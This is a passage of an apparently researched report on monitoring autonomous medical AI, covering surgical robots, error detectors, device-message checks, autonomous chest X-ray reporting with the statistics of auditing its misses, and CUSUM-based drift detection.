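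The system has two levels. The upper level chooses the next task and sends an instruction in words, which the lower level turns into movement. If something has gone slightly wrong, the upper level sends a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To provide examples of recovery, the team deliberately put the robot in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to get out of them.

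The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. It corrected itself about six times per operation and took about five minutes, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming*. In one correction, shown on the team's *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier had moved close to both tubes at once, and the upper level redirected it to one. The university said the robot was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results (Periop Leader, 2025).

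Eight successes are a small sample, compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 31%. Long operations are also hard because every task has to succeed. If each of the 17 tasks independently succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time.

The organs came from dead animals, so the robot did not face real bleeding, breathing or a fogged lens, as ZME Science points out. The team tried red dye in place of blood, but dye on a dead organ only changes its appearance. The cameras on the robot's wrists were also too bulky to fit through the small ports used in keyhole surgery. The work focused on clipping and cutting, according to the project page, although some news reports described complete gallbladder removals.

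### Three live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a controller on 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits, then let it control two robot arms operating on four other live rabbits. In three of them, it performed the operation from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a separate program that enforces the arms' joint limits stopped the robot before the controller could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Because the controller acted in only three animals, its true failure rate could be as high as 63%.

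The robot cut with an electric current. An enforcer let the current flow only if five conditions held: the controller's request exceeded a threshold, the request came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock permitted it. The jaws were closed in all 108 samples recorded while the current was on.

Before handing over control, the surgeon also compared the instruments' state with the range seen in the demonstrations. In two of the three completed operations, two of the six measurements were outside that range, and the surgeon went ahead. The team therefore checked one kind of operating boundary but did not strictly enforce it.

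The simulations before the animal tests show the risk of relying on ordinary test scores. As the team allowed more of the controller's image-processing layers to adapt during training, its error in predicting surgeons' movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

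### The right movement at the wrong step

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on evaluating surgical robots automatically, gives success criteria for gallbladder surgery that show why a monitor has to track the current step. The robot puts three clips on the bile duct, then closes its scissors between the second and third. If it made the same cut before the third clip was on, the gallbladder could leak bile. Because closing the scissors is necessary at one step but unsafe earlier, the monitor needs a rule for each step and information about which step the robot has reached.

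For an insulin pump, the context is a few numbers, such as glucose and active insulin. In surgery, a program usually has to infer the context from images or instrument movements, and the inference can fail badly. Yee and colleagues had planned to use a program that recognised four phases of the operation from video. In the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing, so the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key.

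The phases come in a fixed order, so the team had designed the program never to return to an earlier phase. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, it typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds and could not go back. A monitor that relied on the program would have applied the rules for cutting while the robot was still reaching for the appendix.

### Yasar and Alemzadeh's detector

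Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) had already combined step recognition with error detection for remotely operated robots in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*. They divided tasks into gestures, short units such as pushing a needle through tissue. One neural network identifies the current gesture from the instruments' positions and movements. A second network, trained only on that gesture, then classifies the movement as normal or erroneous.

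The researchers tested the detector on two tasks, suturing and block transfer. Surgeons had performed the suturing on a bench-top model. In block transfer, a simulated robot carried a block and dropped it into a receptacle while the researchers injected faults into its movements. Of 651 injected faults, 392 made the gripper drop the block in the wrong place or too early, and 106 prevented it from letting go at the end. Whether opening the gripper is an error therefore depends on the gesture the robot is performing.

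| | Suturing | Block transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | Surgeons' own mistakes | Injected faults |
| Erroneous gestures | 144 of 793 | 890 of 4,557 |
| Accuracy of gesture recognition | 84.5% | 95.2% |
| F1 of the whole detector | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Average "reaction time window" | 57 ms | 1,693 ms |

In the paper, a positive reaction time means the detector flagged an error before it happened. But in the suturing results for each gesture, detection was on average 0.34 ms late for the best gesture and 167 ms late for the next best. The 57 ms figure is therefore poor evidence of advance warning, and a surgeon could not react in that time anyway. The 1.7 seconds for block transfer would be more useful, but it comes from a simulation.

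In suturing, a network given correct gesture labels caught 75% of erroneous samples, compared with 73% for a similar network without them, a smaller gain than the argument for step-dependent rules might suggest. The best version still wrongly flagged about 27% of normal samples. At 30 samples a second, that averages about eight false flags per second of normal suturing, so a practical system would have to combine many samples before alerting anyone.

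Many of the "errors" were signs of clumsiness, such as needing more than one attempt to position the needle. Yasar and Alemzadeh acknowledge that not every erroneous gesture leads to harm, and their detector did not rank errors by severity.

Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022) later reached an F1 of 0.95 in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*. Their network compares each new movement with stored examples of normal ones and takes a majority vote. They got the best results by pooling examples of the same gesture from suturing and needle passing, which gave each network more errors to learn from.

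The 2020 score of 0.76 and the 2022 score of 0.95 are not directly comparable. The 2022 study assumed that another program had already identified the gesture correctly, while the 2020 score included mistakes in gesture recognition. Both studies used suturing recordings from the same public dataset, but the later one labeled 304 of 641 gestures (47%) as erroneous, compared with 18% in 2020. A detector that flagged every gesture would have an F1 of 0.31 with the 2020 labels and 0.64 with the 2022 labels.

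Neither study settles how to warn a surgeon during a delicate movement. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), a forerunner of the 2020 detector, called this an open problem.

### Rules about instruments and video

A trained network can flag a movement without giving a reason. Explicit rules are easier to inspect, and a group led from Utrecht has tried them in two workshop papers. The first, by Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, in *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, uses linear temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic that works with true-or-false statements at successive moments. One rule is that the instrument must always stay more than a distance d from the aorta, the body's largest artery:

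□(distance > d)

Choosing the distance d is difficult. If d is zero, the monitor warns only on contact. If it is 1 cm, the monitor will flag necessary work, because surgeons sometimes have to operate closer than that. A good limit depends on the phase of the operation and on the instrument's speed and direction, so even this simple rule requires the monitor to identify the current step.

The team tried monitoring instrument movements during two stitches on a research version of the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, but gives no accuracy figures. One rule, meant to check the direction of suturing, requires the instrument's position along the wound to increase at every moment until the surgeon ties the knot. A surgeon who paused or moved back slightly to begin the next stitch would violate the rule as written.

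In *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked 32 surgeons which events deserved a warning. Excessive force on tissue was the most common choice, at 81%. Three-quarters chose an active heat source too near a vital structure, and the same share chose a collision with a vital structure. The manufacturer of the da Vinci robot does not give researchers access to its sensors, so the team could not monitor force. They instead tested the rule that was simplest to check from video, that instruments must always stay in view, though only 34% of the surgeons had chosen an instrument leaving view as an event that deserved a warning.

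The monitor ran for 15 minutes during a real stomach cancer operation at the University Medical Center Utrecht, without showing the surgeon any warnings. A neural network marked which pixels belonged to each of four instruments, and the program counted an instrument as present if it had more than 50 pixels. A separate tool then evaluated the rule. Processing took an average of 31.25 ms per frame and at most 36 ms, within the 40 ms between frames. Evaluating the rule took at most 6.1 ms of that.

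Gogoladze and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The rule required all four instruments to be in view at all times, but according to the expert labels, the forceps were visible in only 11 of 30 sampled frames. Even with perfect image recognition, the rule would be false in at least 19 of them. A usable rule would have to take into account which instruments the surgeon is using.

### How recognition errors reach the verdict

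A monitor can evaluate a logical rule correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the image recognition is wrong. The suction tool was absent from 18 of the 30 sampled frames, but the network reported it as present in six of those 18. For this rule, such false detections cause the monitor to miss violations. The network also overlooked the tool in two of the 12 frames where it was visible, which would cause false warnings. The team had fine-tuned the network on oesophagus operations, not stomach operations, which may explain some of the mistakes.

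Small error rates add up in video. If the network misses a visible instrument in 1% of frames, a monitor running at 25 frames a second reports 15 false violations a minute. Waiting for five such frames in a row would remove most isolated errors and delay a real warning by only a fifth of a second, but it would not help much when smoke or blood hides the instrument for several seconds.

### Connecting devices that nobody has tested together

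Messages between devices are easier to check than images because they contain exact values. *Runtime Verification of Web Services for Interconnected Medical Devices*, by Decker, Kühn and Thoma, describes a monitoring framework built at the University of Lübeck for equipment from different manufacturers. The law usually requires manufacturers to test and certify devices in the combination a hospital will use, which is impractical if any microscope might connect to any surgical tool. The framework instead relies on each device having a published interface, and checks the messages between devices during use.

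One example is brain surgery with a microscope and an ultrasound dissector, a hand-held tool that breaks up tissue. The dissector's control unit is not sterile, so the surgeon has to ask someone else to change its power. Connecting the devices lets the surgeon control the dissector from the microscope. While the surgeon presses the microscope's foot switch, the microscope sends a "continue" message at least every 200 ms, and the dissector switches off if 250 ms pass without one.

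| Rule | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Settings stay within permitted ranges and steps | The dissector receives an invalid setting |
| Messages arrive in the order in which the microscope sent them | An old setting overwrites a newer one |
| During use, a message arrives at least every 250 ms | The dissector stops unexpectedly |
| During use, both devices show the same settings | The surgeon works with the wrong power in mind |

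Suppose the surgeon sets the dissector's power to 80%, then lowers it to 60%, but the network delays the first message. The messages carry sequence numbers, so the monitor detects that they are out of order when message 5 (80%) arrives after message 6 (60%). Software on the dissector can hold each message until the monitor has checked it, and discard the late one before it raises the power back to 80%.

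The rules don't depend on how either device works internally, so the approach can cover two devices that nobody has tested together. But someone still has to write rules for that kind of pairing. The monitor also can't detect when a dissector reports 60% power but delivers 90%, because every message would look correct.

Decker and colleagues tested the monitor on software stand-ins for the two devices. Each message took about 12 ms with monitoring, 2.4 times as long as without it but far below the 250 ms limit. The benchmark did not measure how many real faults the monitor would catch.

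### When stopping is dangerous

Discarding a message is fairly safe with the dissector because switching it off is usually harmless. Even if the monitor wrongly discarded an "off" message, the dissector would stop 250 ms after the last "continue". Decker and colleagues acknowledge that blocking messages can add risk in other applications.

A surgical robot often has no single safe state. It can wait between placing two clips without much harm, but waiting could be the worst response if it has just cut an artery that is still bleeding. Different parts of the robot may also need different fallbacks. If a monitor detects a fault during a cut, it should switch off the current at once, but opening the grasper at the same time could release a vessel that the grasper was holding shut. The right fallback therefore also depends on the step, and a monitor that misidentifies the step may trigger the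 wrong one.

Unplanned stops do happen. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian used an experimental remote-controlled robot to work on a live pig's gallbladder. Feedback from the robot stalled for 3.7 of the 32.5 minutes, until the software was restarted. The stop in the fourth rabbit was a much easier test than a stop halfway through the cut would have been, because it came before the controller had moved an instrument, and a surgeon was ready to continue by hand.

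### Self-correction compared with an independent monitor

Axel Krieger, one of the investigators behind SRT-H, told Science Friday that the robot corrects small errors itself and that a surgeon would supervise it and could take over. Unlike a monitor that can only stop the robot, self-correction lets it try again without interrupting the operation, for example when a clip applier misses its target. The robot made about six corrections per operation, so a monitor that halted it at every error would have made it unusable.

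But the correction comes from the same system that made the error. If the upper level mistakes the main bile duct for the smaller duct it should cut, it will instruct the lower level to clip the wrong tube and find nothing to correct. Self-correction also works only for errors the robot can reverse, such as a badly positioned clip applier, and not for a wrong cut.

The checks in the rabbit experiments were more independent. The joint-limit program and the test for closed jaws used measurements from the robot itself, so they could work even if the controller had misread the camera image. However, they checked the robot's state, not the anatomy. If the jaws had closed on the wrong piece of bowel, every automatic condition for turning on the electric current could still have been met, leaving only the operator's interlock to prevent the cut.

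An independent check is therefore most valuable just before an irreversible action, and it has to cover the tissue as well as the instrument. A second recognition program could do this, but it might make the same mistakes if it was trained on the same images. A surgeon could confirm each cut, but then the cut would no longer be autonomous.

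## Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist: auditing a sample

A surgeon watching a robot usually sees its mistakes as they happen. But if a program reports a chest X-ray as normal and no radiologist looks at the image, a mistake can stay hidden until the patient falls ill months later. The faulty report looks like a correct one, so the hospital has to search for errors.

The best-documented program of this kind is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. When ChestLink calculates with high confidence that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal, it issues a normal report on its own. It passes all other X-rays, including many normal ones, to radiologists. The main danger is that ChestLink will report an abnormal X-ray as normal, because no radiologist will read that X-ray.

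### Where programs can report alone

In 2022, ChestLink received a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* calls it the first certificate for a fully autonomous imaging program and says it opens 32 European markets. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara's breast-screening program also gained a CE certificate in September 2026 for reporting normal exams without direct review by a radiologist.

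A CE mark allows a company to sell a program for this use, but national law may still require a doctor to check each report. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tried ChestLink on about 20,000 films and found it could report 15% to 20% of them. A physician there still has to validate every result, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospital trust launched a pilot in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal films for radiologists, and the goal is to use it later without review (Oxipit, 2025). Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the United Kingdom, where the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report.

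Projects outside Europe also keep a radiologist involved. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic where doctors can act immediately on a film that a program classifies as normal, but a radiologist still reports every film. In the United States, the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to an Aidoc program that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but is not an approval.

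The clearest example of live autonomous use is a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that performs health checks on employees, drivers and people going abroad. According to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, patients can go home at once if the company's ChestLink program clears their films. The company says the program can report 26% of all chest X-rays at the polyclinic that runs the clinic, but it gives no count of missed findings. The law firm Sorainen announced that Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, chose Oxipit's software for its network in February 2025, but the contract is not evidence that any film is reported without a radiologist.

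### Five studies of missed findings

Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on primary-care films from Oulu, Finland. One investigator worked for Oxipit. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on Danish hospital films. Dyer and colleagues had earlier tested another program on British hospital films.

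These three retrospective studies used old films. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. A program called Annalise analysed new films, but its results did not affect patients' care. In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) sorted new films from preventive health checks.

| Study | Design | Films | Called normal by the program | Missed findings | Misses as a share of films called normal |
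|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu | Retrospective | 9,579 | 1,701 (18%) | 9 potentially significant, none critical | 0.5% |
| Denmark | Retrospective | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10 abnormal, including 1 critical | 7.7% |
| Dyer, United Kingdom | Retrospective | 3,887 | 584 (15%) | 13 abnormal, including 4 critical | 2.2% |
| Five NHS sites | Prospective, silent | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 clinically significant | 0.25% |
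| Moscow | Prospective | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290 clinically significant | 0.09% |

The nine Oulu misses were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight increases in lung density and one small collection of fluid around a lung. Dyer's four critical misses were more serious: a lung nodule, two lung masses and an area of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The last column divides the misses by the number of films that the program called normal. Investigators often divide by all films instead, which gives a much lower figure. Storey and colleagues, for example, report a miss rate of 0.05%, but the program would have sent four-fifths of the films in that calculation to a radiologist. Counting only the films it called normal gives 0.25%, and the miss rate found in an audit of automatic reports should be compared with that figure.

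The share of films called normal that are actually abnormal also depends on how many patients are ill. In the Danish study, 72% of the films were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of those, but the ten it missed made up 7.7% of the films it called normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), includes a study of 1.3 million films from visa screening in the United Arab Emirates, where only 1.5% were abnormal. The program there flagged a smaller share of the abnormal films, 96.2%, yet only 0.08% of the films it called normal were abnormal. A hospital therefore can't assume that a rate measured in healthy travellers will hold for its own patients.

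The definition of a miss matters just as much. In Oulu, the original radiologists had mentioned some finding on 156 (9%) of the films that ChestLink called normal. Two radiologists on the study team reviewed those films and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant or over-diagnosed, which left the 0.5% in the table. Many of these decisions seem reasonable, since a healed rib fracture, for example, needs no treatment. But the team also dismissed findings visible only from the side, because the software analysed only frontal images at the time. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition of "normal" before anyone uses such programs, and they want manufacturers to disclose theirs.

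The Oulu and NHS investigators re-read films only where the program and the radiologist's report disagreed. If both missed the same tumour, the film was scored as a correct normal result, so the true miss rates are probably higher than those in the table.

Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low, and only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective. Their pooled specificity, the share of normal films that a program clears, also looks unreliable. They list the Moscow program's specificity as 100%, apparently because they counted every film it passed to radiologists as abnormal. That would mean 45% of the people screened had abnormal films, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%.

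Neither prospective study in the table shows what happens once radiologists stop reading the cleared films. The NHS trial was silent, meaning the AI's output did not affect patient care, and the Moscow investigators list legal authorisation of autonomous use as a next step.

### Radiologists miss findings too

The Danish study also checked the radiologists' original reports for the same patients. Those reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal films, compared with 99.1% for ChestLink. They identified 93.5% of the critical films, missing 39 of 597, while ChestLink identified 99.8%, missing one of 617.

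This comparison makes the program look better than it is. ChestLink achieved its sensitivity by also flagging 72% of the normal films, and a radiologist who did that would be useless. Radiologists may also see harmless or long-known changes but leave them out of a report.

Even if the comparison were fair, removing the radiologist from the cleared films would not correct the radiologists' misses. ChestLink would pass nearly all the abnormal films they missed back to radiologists, who could miss the same findings again. The important number is how many of ChestLink's ten misses a radiologist would have caught, which is about seven at the average rate of 72.3%. It could be fewer, because films that a program misreads may also be harder for people.

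*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* gives a more useful estimate of human error. This two-centre study used another Oxipit program to compare 25,104 films with the radiologists' reports. The program flagged 5,289 possible omissions, and a review confirmed 47 clinically relevant misses, or 0.2% of all the films. That is close to the 0.25% in the NHS trial, although the figures are not strictly comparable. The double-reading study could find only the misses that its program detected, and far more of its films were abnormal than would be in a group that a program had already cleared.

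### Setting the threshold and keeping unsuitable films out

A program that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist calculates the probability that each film is abnormal and reports only the films for which that probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the program clear more films, including more abnormal ones.

The Danish group measured this trade-off with Annalise in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. Of 1,961 films, 730 were unremarkable. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that the program could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of those, or about 180 to 385 films, depending on the threshold. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* adds that the program made fewer critical misses than physicians in many cases, but its rate of critical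 misses was above 1% at a sensitivity of 95.4%. Leiden is now testing whether slightly lower sensitivity would be acceptable if it cleared more films. Any such change in sensitivity alters the predicted error rate, so earlier audit results no longer apply.

A low probability means little for a kind of film the developers never tested. ChestLink therefore reports only on films of standing adults, taken with the X-rays passing from back to front. A film of someone lying in bed can make a normal heart look enlarged and hide fluid around the lungs. The Oulu team also excluded pregnant women and films that were blurred, rotated or missing part of the lungs. In all, they left out 421 of 10,000 films.

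In live use, software has to apply these rules to every film before it can issue a report. This runtime check on inputs sends any film that fails to a radiologist. But age and position usually come from labels stored with the image, and a wrong label can let an unsuitable film through. Software can also check the image itself. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a set of tools for this, which their developers tested on data from 39 centres in seven countries.

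Some patients are unsuitable for reasons that no image check can detect. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A hospital could use the doctor's request to send these patients' X-rays to a radiologist automatically, but only if the doctor wrote down the symptoms.

### What hospitals lose when nobody reads the film

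Radiology departments normally find mistakes through discrepancy audits, comparing a second radiologist's reading with the first report. Nash and colleagues point out that departments lose this method when radiologists take no part in reporting. Departments would also lose the informal corrections made when a radiologist notices something odd and asks a colleague.

Reports of harm are a poor substitute for auditing a sample. A missed cancer is reported only if a doctor later diagnoses it, someone looks back at the earlier film and recognises that the tumour was visible, and that person files a report. If each of the three steps happened half the time, only one miss in eight would be reported, possibly years later. Nash and colleagues expect adverse-event reporting to be insufficient because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

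So a lack of known errors means little unless someone has looked for them. In 2022, Oxipit said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 films in pilots without a clinically relevant error, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. If the program had cleared 20% of those films and missed findings at the rate Annalise did in the NHS trial, it would have made about 250 clinically significant misses. Either ChestLink performed far better than Annalise, or the pilots used a narrower definition of error or a less thorough search.

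### Auditing a random sample

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the program classified as normal. Suppose a hospital's program reports 1,000 films a month and radiologists read 10% of them. After six months, they will have read 600 of 6,000.

If they find no misses, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 3/600, or 0.5%. If they do find misses, the bound is still the miss rate at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5%. Let m be the expected number of misses in the sample at that rate. For one miss, solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05 gives m ≈ 4.74. For two, solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05 gives m ≈ 6.30. Dividing m by 600 gives the rates below.

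| Misses in 600 audited films | Best estimate | Upper bound (95%) | Misses among all 6,000 films at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 30 |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% | 47 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% | 63 |

A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate by more than half, and two misses double it. A hospital that had promised to keep the miss rate below 0.5% could no longer support that claim after one miss, even though its best estimate would still be well under 0.5%.

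An audit will often find misses even when the program is working as expected. At the 0.25% miss rate from the NHS trial, 6,000 reports contain about 15 misses, and the audit finds 1.5 of them on average. The chance that it finds none in six months is only 22%. If the hospital suspends the program whenever the audit finds three misses in six months, it would suspend a program that was still working as expected about 19% of the time. If the miss rate had doubled to 0.5%, it would suspend the program only about 58% of the time.

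The audit also does little for the patients whose films nobody read. With a 10% sample, each miss has a 90% chance of going undetected. A random audit is for deciding whether the program should continue, and it cannot replace the reading those patients would otherwise have had.

These calculations assume the auditors catch every miss, but most misses in the NHS trial involved subtle or overlapping lesions. If auditors catch only half of such findings, a clean audit supports a bound of 1%, not 0.5%. They may also look less carefully if they know the program has called a film normal. Hospitals can reduce that problem by mixing audit films into radiologists' ordinary work without marking them. They can also have two people read each film independently.

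### Small groups and rare cancers

An average miss rate can hide a serious problem in a small group of patients. Suppose 5% of the cleared films, or 300 in six months, come from a new X-ray machine. The random audit covers about 30 of them. If it finds no misses, the upper bound on that machine's miss rate is still about 10%. Reading all 300 and finding no misses would lower the bound to 1%, but would require 270 extra readings. The same approach works for ethnic minorities, for whom Nash and colleagues say some studies have found lower sensitivity.

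Missed cancers are even harder to find by random sampling because they are rare. If the program misses a cancer on one in every 1,000 films it clears, six patients are affected in six months, and there is a 53% chance that the sample includes none of them. A better method is to match all 6,000 cleared films with later CT scans and cancer diagnoses, then re-examine the earlier film of anyone found to have lung cancer. This takes few readings and can find tumours that an auditor would also have missed. But the results may arrive a year or more after the mistake, and a radiologist still has to judge whether the tumour was visible on the earlier film.

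Hospitals can find misses faster by using a second program to choose films for review. In the double-reading study, about 0.9% of the flagged films contained a relevant miss, more than four times the rate in the whole set, and reviewing them took under five hours. This approach can also be less productive. Alanampa, Keski-Filppula and Tervonen (2026) used a program to re-check nearly 10,000 Finnish films that radiologists had already reported. It identified nine clinically significant findings, but in 395 of the 410 films with a previously unreported nodule, the nodule was clinically insignificant.

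A targeted sample cannot replace the random one. The second program picks unusual films, so the miss rate among them does not apply to the rest, and any tumour that both programs miss is left out of the sample.

### How much time the audit leaves

Reporting normal chest X-rays automatically saves radiologists the few minutes it takes to read and report each one. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays, cited by the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong at a 2025 conference debate, in which the average film took about 189 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 automatic reports a month would save 52.5 hours. Auditing 10% of them would take radiologists about 5 hours, leaving a saving of about 47. The actual saving would be somewhat lower, since normal films are usually quicker to read than average.

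In the same trial, radiologists who worked from AI-generated drafts needed 160 seconds per film, 29 fewer than without drafts. If a hospital's program clears 20% of films, as in the NHS trial, 1,000 automatic reports a month means 5,000 films in total. Saving 29 seconds on each film would free about 40 hours a month, with a radiologist still looking at every one. Letting the program report films without a radiologist may therefore save only a few more hours a month, unless it clears a much larger share.

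Greater certainty requires auditors to read more films. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, they need to read about 3,000 films without finding a miss. That takes two and a half years if they sample 10% of films and six months if they sample 50%, but the larger sample uses up half the time saved by reporting without a radiologist. Ten similar hospitals could instead pool their 10% samples and reach 6,000 films in six months, though the combined figure could hide a high miss rate at one hospital.

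A hospital can also do most of its checking at the beginning. Oxipit starts each installation with a retrospective analysis of the customer's own films. For several months after that, radiologists could read every film the program clears, and reduce the sample only if the results are good. They would have to increase it again after a software update, a new X-ray machine or a change of threshold.

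In Moscow, automatic sorting cut costs by 43.7% over five months. Vasilev and colleagues project that the saving would still be 40.4% if a second, independent program were added and a film were cleared only when both programs classified it as normal. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors, which seems too optimistic because two programs can easily miss the same faint tumour behind a rib.

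### Should hospitals remove the reader?

The case for reporting X-rays without a radiologist is strongest where radiologists are scarce. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to an automatic report is a late one from a radiologist. The time radiologists spend on normal X-rays also delays diagnosis for people with cancer.

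At the conference debate, the radiologist Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist checks by hand. Laboratories can trust their analysers partly because they regularly test them on samples with known values, so his analogy also supports auditing the program. His opponent, Warren Gefter, argued that autonomous AI needs reliable, continuous detection of drift, which he said does not exist. But he accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal films. The two disagreed mainly about programs that write complete reports.

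Removing the reader would also leave the remaining radiologists with a more difficult mix of films, which could increase fatigue and might make them less sure of what normal looks like. Trainees would get less practice. The audit helps a little because it returns some normal films to the worklist. Other objections are harder to meet. There is no established framework for deciding who is responsible when an autonomous program makes a mistake, and in a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous use.

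The Danish results give hospitals little reason to remove the radiologist for patients who are already ill. ChestLink cleared only 9% of the films, and one in 13 of those was abnormal. Health checks on people without symptoms are much more promising, because programs can clear far more films with far fewer misses. Kaunas is therefore a sensible place to start, and an audit there would be especially valuable because patients are already going home on the basis of the program's result.

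## Imaging AI: detecting change when correct answers are missing

A program can process a chest X-ray in seconds, but the confirmed diagnosis may take a year or more to arrive. Even an audit of 10% of films can take half a year to show that the program's misses have doubled. Drift can make the program worse in the meantime.

Hospitals can watch several signals that don't require a diagnosis.

| Signal | A change that would show up | A change that could go unnoticed |
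|---|---|---|
| Image properties stored with the file, such as scanner and view | Side views start arriving among frontal ones | A fault that blurs images but leaves the labels correct |
| Patient mix | More inpatients | Sicker patients of the same age and sex |
| Internal representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts each image | Noisier images | A new disease visible in only a few films |
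| Output frequency | The share of films flagged as abnormal jumps from 20% to 30% | Missed findings and false positives that rise together |
| Confidence | More scores close to the decision threshold | Confident mistakes |

All five are indirect. A change in any of them is a reason to suspect that the error rate has changed, but the hospital needs reference answers to find out whether it has.

### A chart that adds up small changes

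Output frequency is the easiest signal to monitor. Suppose a program reads 400 films a week and normally flags 20% of them as abnormal. Chance alone makes the weekly rate vary, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A lasting rise to 22% would be hard to notice in any one week, but it would show up in a running total of the weekly differences from 20%.

This is what a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart does. The hospital sets a target (20%), an allowance for harmless variation (1 point) and an alarm threshold (8 points). Each week, it updates a running sum S:

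new S = old S + weekly rate − 20 − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| Week | Films flagged | Rate minus 21 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24% | +3 | 4 |
| 5 | 22% | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 23% | +2 | 7 |
| 7 | 20% | −1 | 6 |
| 8 | 24% | +3 | 9: alarm |

No single week was more than two standard deviations above the target. A threshold of 4 points would have triggered the alarm in week 5 but would cause more false alarms. If the weekly rates follow a normal distribution, the trade-off is roughly as follows.

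| Alarm threshold | Average time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 20% | Average delay after a rise to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| 6 points | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 8 points | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 10 points | 18 years | 10 weeks |

Each extra two weeks of delay makes false alarms about three times rarer. Larger changes trigger the alarm sooner. After a jump to 24%, an alarm with the 8-point threshold goes off in about three weeks.

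A second chart can add up shortfalls below the target. For a program that reports normal films without a radiologist, a fall is more worrying than a rise, because fewer flagged films mean more films that nobody reads. Running both charts halves the average time to a false alarm.

### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of chart alongside two other signals. They installed FAMOS at two NHS trusts and used it to monitor two commercial chest X-ray programs. Some of the investigators work for Newton's Tree, the London company whose platform runs FAMOS.

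In this federated design, each hospital keeps its own data. The programs and the monitor run on the hospital's network, and only aggregated results that identify no patient go to a central dashboard. The dashboard's figures took an average of 20 seconds to include a new X-ray. A company or regulator could in principle compare a program's behaviour across many hospitals without receiving any X-rays.

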